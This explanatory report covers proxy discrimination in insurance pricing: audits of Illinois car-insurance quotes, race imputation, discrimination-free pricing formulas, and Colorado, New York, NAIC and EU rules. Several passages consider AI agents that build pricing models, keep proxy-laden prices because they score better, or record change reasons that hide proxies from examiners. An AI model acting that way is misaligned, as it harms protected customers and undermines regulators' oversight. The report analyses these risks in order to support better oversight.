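For the blind price in zone 1, the implied propensity is (520 − 440)/(540 − 440) = 0.8, the group's share of the zone. In zone 0 it is 0.2. The discrimination-free prices give 0.5 in both zones. An insurer could apply this formula to an agent's model without knowing which columns the agent had built, and check whether the implied propensities rise and fall with the real ones. It would need reliable estimates of each group's costs, and the formula fails where those costs are the same. The toolbox also assumes that the insurer knows every customer's protected attribute.

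### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Outsiders who can see only quoted prices face a different statistical problem. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Fei Huang and Giles Hooker revisit the Illinois quotes that ProPublica collected in 2017. The quotes come from 34 car insurers across 923 zip codes, and all are for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half the residents were not white.

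Huang and Hooker first checked whether prices in these zip codes were higher after controlling for average local losses and location in Chicago. The usual formula for standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, assumes that prices contain random noise of constant size. But an insurer's algorithm always returns the same quote for the same driver and address. The differences between the quotes and the audit model's predictions come from the insurer's territories, tiers and other rules, and may be larger in some kinds of zip code than in others.

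They therefore used a "sandwich" estimator, which takes the size of the unexplained part from each observation instead of assuming it is constant. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. An auditor could not have known in advance whether the ordinary formula overstated or understated the uncertainty for a particular company.

Huang and Hooker also reversed the burden of proof. An insurer passes only if the data show that the price gap is within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year, and that the price ratio is within a set limit. If the estimate is too uncertain, the result is "insufficient information" instead of a pass. All 34 insurers failed. Prices in the mainly minority zip codes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white zip codes with comparable losses. These gaps were large enough for the ordinary method to detect too, so the correction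 did not change that result.

It made a much bigger difference to the coefficient-shift test. Huang and Hooker measured how much the coefficient on local losses changed when they added the minority indicator. The practice they describe as standard treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both coefficients come from the same quotes, so most of the sampling error is common to both and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

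Allowing for this reduced the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. Metropolitan Property and Casualty's coefficient shifted by 12.5%, which is 1.34 standard errors under the standard formula, too few to be significant, and 15.73 under the corrected one. The standard formula flagged no insurers, while the corrected one showed a significant shift at all 34. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 whose shift also exceeded 10%.

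The 10% limit is their own judgement, and it determined which companies they flagged. Geico Indemnity exceeded it with a shift of 10.2%, while Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty fell short at 9.3%. A regulator using this test would need to set the limit before seeing the results.

Using prices instead of claims also changes what the test can detect. In the postal example, the blind price is exactly 420 + 100x. Adding group membership to a model of these prices leaves the zone's coefficient at $100, because the zone already explains every price. The test therefore finds no shift, even though $60 of the coefficient comes from the zone's correlation with group membership. In Illinois, a shift appeared because the quotes also varied with an omitted factor related to racial composition. That factor could have been a proxy for race or a local cost that the state's loss figures did not capture.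 The 16 flags are good reasons to examine those insurers' claims data, but they do not establish proxy discrimination.

Zip-level data describe neighbourhoods, so they cannot show whether an insurer treated two individuals differently. The loss figures cover all insurers combined for 2012 to 2014, whereas the quotes are from 2017 and for a single type of driver. Powell's objection that losses in small zip codes are partly luck also applies, because an imprecise measure of risk misses some real differences, which the minority indicator can then pick up.

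But luck alone probably does not explain the gap. Average losses were 11.6% higher in the mainly minority zip codes, while average premiums were 35.5% higher. This comparison does not depend on selecting zip codes by their recorded losses, the step Powell criticised. However, it cannot account for costs specific to each insurer or for changes after 2014.

### Imputing race from names and addresses

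To move from neighbourhoods to individual customers, an auditor who has no record of race must estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g a place. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that place. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and 70% of people with the customer's surname belong to group A. If the customer's neighbourhood contains one in 10,000 of all members of group A and three in 10,000 of group B, the probability that the customer belongs to group A is 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3), or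 about 44%. A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for example where relatives with the same surname live near one another. Greengard and Gelman have proposed an improvement that uses voter files to count how often surnames and places occur together, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). Derby, Dowd and Mortenson compared BIFSG with recorded race in US tax data and found that it tends to overstate the probability that non-White people are White (*Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, 2025).

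Such errors can make a gap between groups look smaller. Under the blind prices in the postal example, members pay $500 on average and non-members $440. If an auditor labels 90% of each group correctly and the errors are unrelated to the zone, customers labelled as members pay 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $440 = $494 on average. Those labelled as non-members pay $446, so the measured gap is $48 instead of $60. Xin and colleagues prove the general version, in which each estimated group effect is a weighted mixture of the true ones.

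But errors related to address can make the gap look larger. If the auditor labelled everyone in zone 1 as a member and everyone in zone 0 as a non-member, the measured gap would be the full $100 between the zones. Real imputation also uses surnames, but it still relies on address, which affects the price too. Xin and colleagues found such errors when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by zip code. The errors varied with the zip code's racial and economic make-up and correlated with the part of the premium that their model left unexplained. The earlier lending studies they review found exaggerated gaps in some cases and understated gaps in others.

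The coefficient-shift test is particularly sensitive to wrong labels. With the same 90%-correct labels, adding imputed membership to the claims model would reduce the zone's coefficient from $100 to about $68, so the test would detect only $32 of the $60 proxy effect. Using each customer's estimated probability of membership in the model, instead of assigning the customer to the likelier group, could help. If the probabilities were accurate, and surnames predicted claims only through group membership, the model would recover the zone's own $40 effect.

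Sharma's test needs a similar adjustment. If the imputation gives every member a 0.9 probability of membership and every non-member 0.1, a region where 95% of people are members would appear to be only 86% members, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails for zip codes when the imputation uses geography, which is a serious gap because location is one of the variables regulators most want to test.

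Imputing race adds uncertainty as well as bias. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2024) explains that standard errors from ordinary regression software are too small because they ignore the uncertainty in the imputed race labels. The paper proposes a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis many times to include that uncertainty but does not correct the bias.

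Insurers cite some of these problems as reasons not to use imputed race at all. Klarkowski adds that BIFSG was not designed for insurance regulation, does not account for multiracial people and households, and has no reliable counterpart for traits such as religion or sexual orientation. The first objection is weak. According to ORCAA's *BISG Conference Summary Paper*, the research organisation RAND developed BISG with fairness testing in mind, and comparing average outcomes between groups is much the same task in insurance as elsewhere. The other two objections are stronger, though the lack of a counterpart for other traits is no reason to avoid testing for race.

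The method used to infer race is biased towards labelling people as White, but this does not always work against insurers. The errors mix the groups, which can hide a disparity and help an insurer pass the test. Before relying on the method, a regulator could measure its errors on a sample of customers whose race is known. The regulator could also match policies with official records itself, as Texas did for its study of credit scores, so that the insurer never receives the data.

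## Methods that take the forbidden signal out of a price

An insurer that finds a proxy can delete the variable, but in the postal example that would also remove the $40 that busier streets add to everyone's cost in zone 1. Actuaries have worked out a correction that keeps the $40 and removes only the $60 that comes from the zone's correlation with group membership, but to apply it the insurer has to put the protected attribute back into the model.

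### Fitting with the attribute, then averaging it out

The method that Lindholm and colleagues propose has two steps. The insurer first fits a claims model that includes the protected attribute, so that each variable gets credit only for its own effect. In the postal example, this model gives expected costs of $400 for non-members and $500 for members in zone 0, and $440 and $540 in zone 1. The insurer then averages the two costs within each zone, using the same weights in both zones. The usual weights are the groups' shares of all customers, which here are one half each:

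zone 0: 0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $500 = $450

zone 1: 0.5 × $440 + 0.5 × $540 = $490

In general, the discrimination-free price is

h(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) × P*(d)

where P*(d) is the fixed weight on each value of the protected attribute. The blind price has the same form, but its weights are P(d | x), which change from zone to zone. With fixed weights, a customer's address no longer affects the guess about membership. The insurer uses the attribute to build the model but needs only the zone to quote a price.

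| | Expected cost | Blind price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | $420 | $420 | $450 |
| Zone 1 | $520 | $520 | $490 |
| Members, on average | $532 | $500 | $482 |
| Non-members, on average | $408 | $440 | $458 |
| Everyone | $470 | $470 | $470 |

The zones' prices now differ by $40, which is the zone's own effect. The correction ends proxy discrimination, but members still pay $24 more than non-members on average because more of them live on the busier streets.

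In the invented health portfolio where most smokers are women, the correction cuts the apparent effect of smoking from 0.053 claims a year to 0.016. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) applied the method to race and found that the price gap between Black and white customers shrank most, while the gap between white customers and those of other races hardly changed.

The correction works with any type of model and can handle complex proxies. Even if an agent had added the ten products that together reveal membership, the prices would still be $450 and $490.

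But the first step must separate the effects of membership and zone correctly. Many machine-learning methods shrink coefficients to avoid overfitting. Suppose such a method gave membership a coefficient of $70 instead of $100. The zone coefficient would rise by $18, to $58, to make up part of the missing $30. Averaging out membership would then leave that $18 in the price. Lindholm and colleagues point out that their price is free of proxy discrimination within whatever model the insurer has fitted, even a poor one. That is true by their definition, but a customer in zone 1 can still be charged the extra $18 if the model has misjudged where the costs come from.

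### Keeping the total premium right

The average price in the example stays at $470 because membership adds the same $100 in both zones. In the multiplicative models that insurers normally use, the correction can change the average price. Suppose membership multiplies the cost by 1.25 and living in zone 1 multiplies it by 1.10. Membership then adds $100 in zone 0 but $110 in zone 1, where most members live. Equal weights underrepresent this expensive combination, so the corrected prices of $450 and $495 bring in an average of only $472.50 per customer, while claims average $474.

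The drift varies in size. In the smoking example, the corrected prices cover 110.77 claims out of 112. Lindholm and colleagues found a shortfall of about 0.2% in a simulated health portfolio of 100,000 people, and about 4% in their example with pregnancy costs, where age strongly predicts sex and sex affects costs much more at some ages than at others.

An insurer can make up the shortfall by adding the same amount to every premium, here $1.50. If the premiums bring in too much instead, a flat reduction could push some very low ones below zero. Multiplying every premium by the same number avoids this. The insurer can also change the weights. Treating members as 51.4% of customers instead of 50% gives prices of $451.43 and $496.57, which bring in the full $474. In the smoking example, the weight on women would rise from 44.8% to 48.3%. With more than two groups, many sets of weights would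 bring in the right total, and Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the groups' actual shares. None of these adjustments depends on an individual customer's protected attribute, so they don't bring the proxy back.

### Working with missing or disguised attributes

Many insurers have never collected the data this method needs. Lindholm and colleagues accept that customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and may not answer truthfully. They add that collecting the answers, or measuring how well they predict claims, could lead to a legal dispute. However, the insurer does not need an answer from everyone, because it uses the attribute only to fit the model.

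Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, designed a neural network for data in which the protected attribute is missing for some customers. It takes only the permitted variables as inputs. For each customer, it estimates an expected cost for every value of the protected attribute. It also predicts the attribute where it is missing, so customers with incomplete records can still contribute to the estimates. On simulated data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when every record was complete. When some attributes were missing, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records, particularly when most were missing.

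*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method that keeps the sensitive attribute from the insurer. A trusted third party holds only a version with errors added deliberately, so that each entry has a known chance of being wrong. The insurer sends its permitted variables and claims to the third party, which fits the model and returns the prices.

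Suppose 90% of the entries are right. In zone 1, customers recorded as members cost $537 on average and those recorded as non-members cost $471, because each set contains some people from the other group. The third party recovers the members' true average cost by counting each recorded member 1.125 times and each recorded non-member −0.125 times. The negative weight subtracts the people recorded in the wrong group, and the result is exactly $540. Reversing the weights gives $440 for non-members.

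If only 70% of the entries are right, the weights become 1.75 and −0.75, which magnify random fluctuations in claims. Zhang and colleagues saw this in simulations with 5,000 customers, where accuracy fell slightly when the share of correct entries dropped from 90% to 80%, and more steeply from 80% to 70%. If nobody knows the error rate, the third party can estimate it from customers whose attribute is certain, such as graduates of a girls' college. Underestimating the share of correct entries did more harm than overestimating it.

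This technique requires any errors to be unrelated to a customer's other characteristics or claims. Xin and colleagues found that the errors in imputed race vary with the neighbourhood, so imputed race does not meet this requirement.

### Adjusting one variable at a time

Nirek Sharma, whose screen looks for values that reveal group membership, also proposes a way to repair the columns it flags. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a second model, the adjuster, reads a customer's other data and calculates a number to add to the flagged column:

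adjusted value = original value + g(other columns)

The adjuster is trained to lower the highest share of group members in any part of the column's range. Training also penalizes large changes to the column, so that it keeps as much useful information as possible. The protected attribute is not used after training.

In simulated data, every flagged column passed the screen after adjustment. The columns that had predicted the outcome well kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy they had added. Sharma also used the method to adjust education as a predictor of income in Californian census data. People recorded as "some other race" made up about 12% of the data but 29% of those with the least schooling. One version of the adjuster lowered the 29% to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that education had added. Adding random noise to the education column instead removed all of that accuracy and lowered the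 share only to about 20%.

The pricing model may still be able to recover the removed information. If a column holds 12 and the adjuster adds 3, the model receives 15. But it also receives the other columns from which the adjuster calculated the 3, so a flexible model could learn to subtract it again. Sharma measured what the adjusted column reveals alone, not in combination with the rest. The method also ignores claims, so it may alter a column that correlates with the group but whose power to predict claims does not come from that correlation. It suits an insurer that has to defend a single suspicious variable better than one that wants to know its prices are free of proxies.

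### Choosing among equally accurate models

An insurer can sometimes reduce a disparity without any correction by choosing a different model, because two models with the same overall accuracy can treat particular people and groups differently. US disparate impact law uses this possibility in employment, lending and housing. A claimant first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the defendant answers that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that would serve the purpose as well with less disparity.

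An agent that tries hundreds of models could easily select, from those that score about equally well, the one with the smallest gap between groups. How much this reduces the gap depends on what counts as "equally well". Suppose again that yearly claims have a standard deviation of $2,000.

| Prices in the postal example | Average squared error on claims | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blind: $420 and $520 | About 4,001,600 | $60 |
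| Discrimination-free: $450 and $490 | About 4,002,500 | $24 |
| The same for everyone: $470 | About 4,004,100 | $0 |

Luck accounts for so much of the variation in claims that the choice of prices barely affects the score. A rule that accepted any model within 0.1% of the best one would accept all three, including the one that charges everyone the same price regardless of risk. On a holdout of 10,000 policies, the discrimination-free prices would score better than the blind ones about 23% of the time by chance. An insurer whose own test cannot reliably distinguish the two has little basis for claiming that it needs the blind prices for accuracy. But someone's premium can change by $50 even when the score worsens by only a small percentage.

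Scores on past data cannot by themselves show that a model is a less discriminatory alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show this with an absurd lending rule. In the developer's old data, the rule approves only the people who repaid, and in data collected since, it approves everyone. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court has to judge how an alternative would perform in future, partly by whether it is reasonably simple. An agent that picks the model with the smallest disparity out of thousands runs a similar risk, because some of the disparities will be small only by chance.

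Finding the best alternative model is computationally intractable in general, but Laufer and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice. Some of the alternative models they generated at random had smaller disparities on new data, in a few cases with no loss of performance.

Claimants usually lack the data and computing power to build a rival model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the trade-off between accuracy and disparity, fits it to as few as seven small models, and extrapolates to the size of the disputed one. Claimants can then estimate whether a better alternative probably exists without building it. The paper's experiments used synthetic data.

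Both papers concern yes-or-no decisions, so an insurer would have to adapt their measures to premiums. A search for a smaller gap also does not distinguish borrowed weight from a variable's own effect, so it would treat the $24 that remains after the discrimination-free correction as something to remove.

### Who pays for the correction

Non-members cost $408 on average but pay $458 after the correction, so insurers can fairly object that this overcharges the lower-risk group. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) helps examine this objection by separating pooling, which averages costs within a class of customers, from transfers, which move the class's premium away from that average. Here each zone is a class.

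| Customer | Expected cost | Pooling within the zone | Transfer between zones | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, zone 0 | $400 | +$20 | +$30 | $450 |
| Member, zone 0 | $500 | −$80 | +$30 | $450 |
| Non-member, zone 1 | $440 | +$80 | −$30 | $490 |
| Member, zone 1 | $540 | −$20 | −$30 | $490 |

Non-members overpay by an average of $50 across both zones. Pooling accounts for $32 of this, and it exists under blind prices too because it follows from the ban on pricing by membership. The correction adds the other $18. A legislature that bans a rating factor has already accepted the $32 subsidy, though it may not have intended the additional $18. The correction also lowers prices for some people in each group and raises them for others. A non-member in zone 1 saves $30 because the insurer no longer treats everyone there as a probable member, while a member in zone 0 pays $30 more.

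Other formulas divide the cost among customers differently. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) adjusts the probabilities used in pricing until a small change in the protected attribute no longer affects the price. In one of its examples, the riskiest customers pay more than the expected cost for either sex, which an insurer would find hard to justify to them.

Competition is a more serious problem. If only one insurer adopts the correction, its rivals can offer $420 in zone 0 and take its customers there. That insurer is left with zone 1, where it loses $30 on each policy. A rule that binds every insurer prevents this undercutting, though insurers would still have a reason to seek customers mainly in zone 0.

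### Fairness criteria that conflict

Some critics would object that the correction does too little, since members still pay more. Equal average prices are a different aim, however, and the two can pull in opposite directions. Change the postal example so that zone 1 has quieter streets, which reduce everyone's cost by $60:

expected cost = 400 − 60x + 100d

The blind price is now $420 in both zones, because zone 1 acts as a proxy for membership, and the $60 this adds to its price exactly cancels its $60 advantage. Members and non-members therefore pay the same, but because of proxy discrimination the price reflects none of the benefit of living on quieter streets. The discrimination-free prices are $450 in zone 0 and $390 in zone 1. Under these prices, members pay $402 on average and non-members $438, although members cost more to insure.

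Lindholm and colleagues prove in *What is fair?* that avoiding proxy discrimination does not guarantee fairness between groups, nor the reverse. Their earlier discussion paper gives an example of a price that has no proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most common tests of fairness between groups. Demographic parity requires prices to have the same distribution in each group. Equalized odds requires this among customers with the same claims. Predictive parity requires claims to have the same distribution in each group among customers who pay the same price.

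Requiring equal average prices for both groups would also treat insurers inconsistently. In the original postal example, an insurer that could price only by zone would have to charge everyone $470, because its members are concentrated in zone 1. A competitor whose members were spread evenly could keep charging $40 more in zone 1 for the same busy streets. The first insurer could instead equalize the averages by giving members a $12 discount on the discrimination-free price and charging non-members $12 extra. But then two neighbours with the same characteristics would pay different prices because of their group, which is disparate treatment. The discrimination-free price avoids that and is the better fit for a ban on using a trait, but it is unsuitable if the legislature wants groups to pay similar premiums.

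### What happens after the cost model

The discrimination-free price is an estimate of cost, and insurers usually adjust such estimates before quoting. They add expenses and profit, cap price increases and offer discounts. If customers in zone 1 compare prices less often, a model of customer behaviour could add $30 to their premium and bring the price back to $520.

An ordinary rate review could undo the correction. At the corrected prices, claims are 93% of premiums in zone 0 and 106% in zone 1. An actuary who did not know about the correction would conclude that customers in zone 0 were overpaying and those in zone 1 were underpaying. Equalizing the two ratios would restore the uncorrected prices of $420 and $520. An agent instructed to keep prices in line with claims would do the same, and its evidence would satisfy a regulator who asked only for actuarial justification.

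The insurer therefore has to test the price it actually charges customers. One way is to calculate the implied propensity that Côté and colleagues use. If the propensity differs between the zones again, a later step has brought the proxy back.

### What an agent could do alone

Once an agent has the data, it could do most of these calculations on its own, including the averaging and the rebalancing. But if its goal was still to predict claims, it would have no reason to keep the result, because the blind prices are more accurate.

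Another result in *What is fair?* suggests a way to change the goal. The discrimination-free price is also the most accurate price if each customer counts in proportion to

P(d) / P(d | x)

A member in zone 1 then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a non-member there has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In zone 0 the weights are reversed. Both groups are spread evenly across the zones in the weighted data, so the zone no longer predicts membership. On this measure, the error is 3,400 for the blind prices and 2,500 for the corrected ones. An agent that keeps the best-scoring prices would now keep the corrected ones.

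The insurer would have to recalculate the weights whenever the agent added a column, or new proxies could still raise the score. It would also need a reliable estimate of P(d | x), which it could base on a representative sample of customers. And it should keep the weights out of the agent's list of possible predictors, because a weight of 0.625 in zone 1 identifies the customer as a member.

People still have to decide which attributes to protect, who may hold the data, how much accuracy to give up and whether the aim is to remove proxies or to narrow the gap between groups. They must also choose the averaging weights, which can change prices a good deal. In the smoking example, smokers would pay for an extra 0.007 claims a year if all the weight were on men and 0.027 if it were all on women. A regulator could set common weights for all insurers instead of letting each base them on its own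 mix of customers.

Some cases require a judgement that calculation can't provide. If an insurer's customers include graduates of girls' colleges and boys' colleges, it has no claims from men who attended girls' colleges or women who attended boys' colleges. It can drop education from the model or assume that sex changes costs by the same percentage whichever college a person attended. An agent could apply that assumption in seconds, but the insurer has no claims that could test it.

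## Rules now in force for algorithmic pricing

Most current rules on algorithmic pricing leave such judgements to the insurer. Some restrict a model's inputs, some address the effects of its prices on protected groups, and others govern how the insurer builds and supervises it. If an AI agent built the model, the insurer would need different evidence for each type of rule.

### Rules about inputs

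The bans on named factors and California's list of permitted ones both govern inputs. To comply, an insurer has to account for every column in the model, including those its agent created. The "area_loss" column, for example, needs the same legal basis as the postcodes it was derived from. The insurer also has to check how the data was prepared, because an agent that used sex to fill gaps in the mileage data has used a banned factor, even if the model has no column for sex.

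An insurer that keeps the agent's code can trace each column to the raw data. This would show that the agent obeyed the ban, but not whether the permitted columns are proxies for the forbidden one.

### Colorado's rule about outcomes

Colorado also regulates outcomes through *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), which prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits in marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims. The bill places particular emphasis on "external consumer data", which supplements traditional underwriting with information such as credit scores, locations, purchasing habits and education.

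Using such data, or a model that contains them, is unfair discrimination under the law if three conditions are met. The data must correlate with a protected trait, their use must have a disproportionately negative outcome for the group with that trait, and the outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. The definition does not mention intent, so an insurer could not defend itself by showing that its AI agent did not intend to discriminate.

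The phrase about reasonable correlation is hard to apply because the text supports two readings. In the postal example, members of the protected group pay $60 more than non-members on average under the blind prices, and they cost $124 more to insure. If the comparison is with the group's total losses, the blind prices are lawful because the $60 gap does not exceed the $124 difference. On this reading, accurate blind prices would be lawful whenever group membership itself raised costs by a fixed amount. If the comparison is with what the zone itself adds to losses, only $24 of the gap is reasonable and $36 is not. The second reading would prohibit much more, since the first would permit most of the proxies that a good model finds.

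If an agent looks up census data for each postcode, the resulting model falls under the law's provisions on external data. A model that used only the driver's age, car and claims record might fall outside them, though the general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply. The law exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies. It does not require insurers to ask customers about race.

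The law also reduces one reason for insurers not to test, because documents they give the regulator under it are confidential and private litigants cannot use them as evidence. The commissioner can still use them in enforcement.

### Colorado's unfinished numerical test

The 2021 law instructs the insurance commissioner to adopt rules on how insurers should test for discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* proposed such a test for life insurance. Insurers would have estimated each applicant's race from name and address, then compared approval rates and premiums between groups. They could have controlled for age, sex, tobacco use, policy type and coverage amount.

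A difference would have mattered only if it was statistically significant and large enough. The limit for approvals was five percentage points. For premiums, a group's rate per $1,000 of cover had to be at least 5% above the average for all policies. The postal example shows how the premium limit would work, assuming its differences are statistically significant.

| Prices | Members' average premium | Compared with the overall average of $470 | Result |
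|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | $500 | 6.4% higher | Further testing |
| Discrimination-free | $482 | 2.6% higher | No further testing |
| The same for everyone | $470 | Equal | No further testing |

Under the draft, an insurer that exceeded a limit would have had to use estimated race to test which variable was responsible. If the coefficient on any external variable changed in the test, the draft would have deemed that variable unfairly discriminatory and required the insurer to fix the problem.

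This second stage has a serious flaw because it tests approvals or premiums instead of claims. On the blind prices in the postal example, the test would show no shift, so the insurer would find a disparity in its prices and then clear the variable that caused it. The draft could also wrongly flag variables in a complicated model, where a linear regression only approximates the pricing formula. Many coefficients would shift slightly, and the draft set no minimum size for a change.

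The ACLI, the life insurers' trade body, drafted its own version of the testing rule (linked in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). Colorado had adopted neither version by June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026), the state's insurance division reissued a bulletin on 10 June that excuses life, car and health insurers from describing quantitative tests in their annual reports until the division adopts testing rules for their type of insurance.

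Colorado forbids unfair discrimination and requires insurers to have controls against it, but it has no official test for them to pass. An insurer using a model built by an agent would therefore have to choose its own test and defend the choice. Huang and Hooker write in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that Colorado and New York now require firms to demonstrate that their pricing does not discriminate, which is too strong for Colorado.

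### New York's circular letter

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers the use of AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. A circular letter explains how the regulator interprets existing law and does not create new law.

The letter describes an assessment that resembles a disparate impact case. The insurer first checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If so, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the difference. Even if it has one, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs, and document the search.

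If the insurer in the postal example used the blind prices, it would find the $60 gap and explain it by citing claims. It would then have to consider alternatives, including the discrimination-free prices, which narrow the gap to $24 and predict individual claims almost as accurately. New York's approach therefore puts more pressure on this insurer than Colorado's unfinished rules do, even though New York set it out in a letter.

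An agent can do this search with little effort, but its records could embarrass the insurer. They might show that the agent found a model with nearly the same accuracy and half the gap, but discarded it for one that scored slightly better. The insurer would have to explain why it accepted that choice.

Huang and Hooker connect the tests that Colorado and New York have specified with two definitions of fairness. One is the absence of proxy discrimination, and the other is equal premiums for members of different groups with the same legitimate risk factors. Neither regulator says which definition it is testing. An insurer could satisfy one definition and fail the other, so it should ask its regulator which one applies before instructing an agent to meet it.

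### Rules about process

Colorado's process rules are more complete than its numerical rules. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use external data to maintain a system for finding and correcting racial discrimination. The original November 2023 version covered only life insurance. Since 15 October 2025 the regulation has also covered private car insurance and health plans, but not home insurance. It deals only with race, although the state's 2021 law protects other traits too.

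The insurer's board, or a committee of it, must oversee the system. The insurer must keep a version-controlled inventory of the external data, algorithms and models it uses, and give the reason for each material change. It must also monitor how its models perform over time and document how it selects vendors. Every year an officer signs a report of no more than ten pages attesting that the insurer complies. An insurer that cannot attest must submit a plan to correct the problem. For car and health insurers, the first report was due on 1 July 2026.

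An agent could write most of this paperwork, but its reasons for changing the model might be of little use. It can truthfully justify nearly everything it adds, including a proxy, by saying that the addition improved the score. The inventory also covers only what the insurer uses, so an insurer could comply without recording how many variables its agent tested and discarded.

Insurers' duty to correct discrimination also depends on the missing test, because the regulation requires them to remedy discrimination "detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". The division had not yet established any such requirements when it reissued its bulletin in June.

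In many other states, the main guidance on process is the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted by early 2026 (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*). The bulletin calls for insurers to maintain a written programme for their use of AI, covering governance, testing and outside vendors, and restates that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make with AI. It sets no limit on differences between groups. An insurer with an agent-built model would have to show who approved the model, how it was tested and what is monitored, but not that the model is free of proxies.

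The NAIC has since been developing a common set of questions for examiners. A pilot in 12 states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that regulators renamed the questions the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because the old name, AI Systems Evaluation Tool, had caused confusion about their purpose. Some states used them in scheduled examinations, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) notes that the questions are not a certification, a rating or a new law.

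Industry groups heavily criticised the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot before it began, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In September, regulators nevertheless widened the pilot to cover machine learning, Law360 reported in *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. According to minutes from its August meeting, the NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at the autumn meeting, after two rounds of public comment.

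The questions will need to cover the agent as well as the model. An insurer that described only its finished model could truthfully list a generalized linear model with twelve rating factors, and an examiner might not learn that an agent had chosen them. Banking guidance appears to have a similar gap. SR 26-2, the US guidance on managing model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the governance software company Monitaur.

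Experience in lending suggests that examinations matter more than written policies. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test their algorithms for discrimination. Every lender they heard about had a dedicated team, and regulators' examinations were the main reason for this work. Employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe they were discriminated against. Insurance customers are poorly placed to complain about proxies because they see only their own premium. The lending evidence therefore supports using the NAIC's examination questions rather than relying on its bulletin alone, although lenders also faced a ban on disparate impact that most insurers do not.

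These rules mostly do not cover vendors. An NAIC working group on third-party data and models, mentioned in the law firm Mitchell Williams's (2026) summary of the March 2026 meeting, is considering how regulators should oversee the companies that supply them. For now, a state insurance regulator that wants to know how a vendor's agent works will usually have to ask the insurer. Colorado lets the vendor send the documents directly, but the insurer must make sure the vendor does so.

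### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act combines process rules with a list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. Mills gives August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these systems. The EU has since delayed them, and insurers do not have to meet them until December 2027, according to Monitaur.

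Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. A life or health insurer must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Providers could use this data to test for proxies. The Act sets no numerical limit on the difference in premiums between groups.

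Mills also mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Under the Act, those fines apply only to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%.

It is less clear whether the Act covers an ordinary GLM that an agent has fitted. The GLM sets the prices but may be too simple to count as AI, and the agent, which is plainly an AI system, does not price anyone itself. An insurer would be unwise to assume that the GLM is exempt, since the Act applies to systems intended for pricing and a court could treat the agent and its model as a single system.

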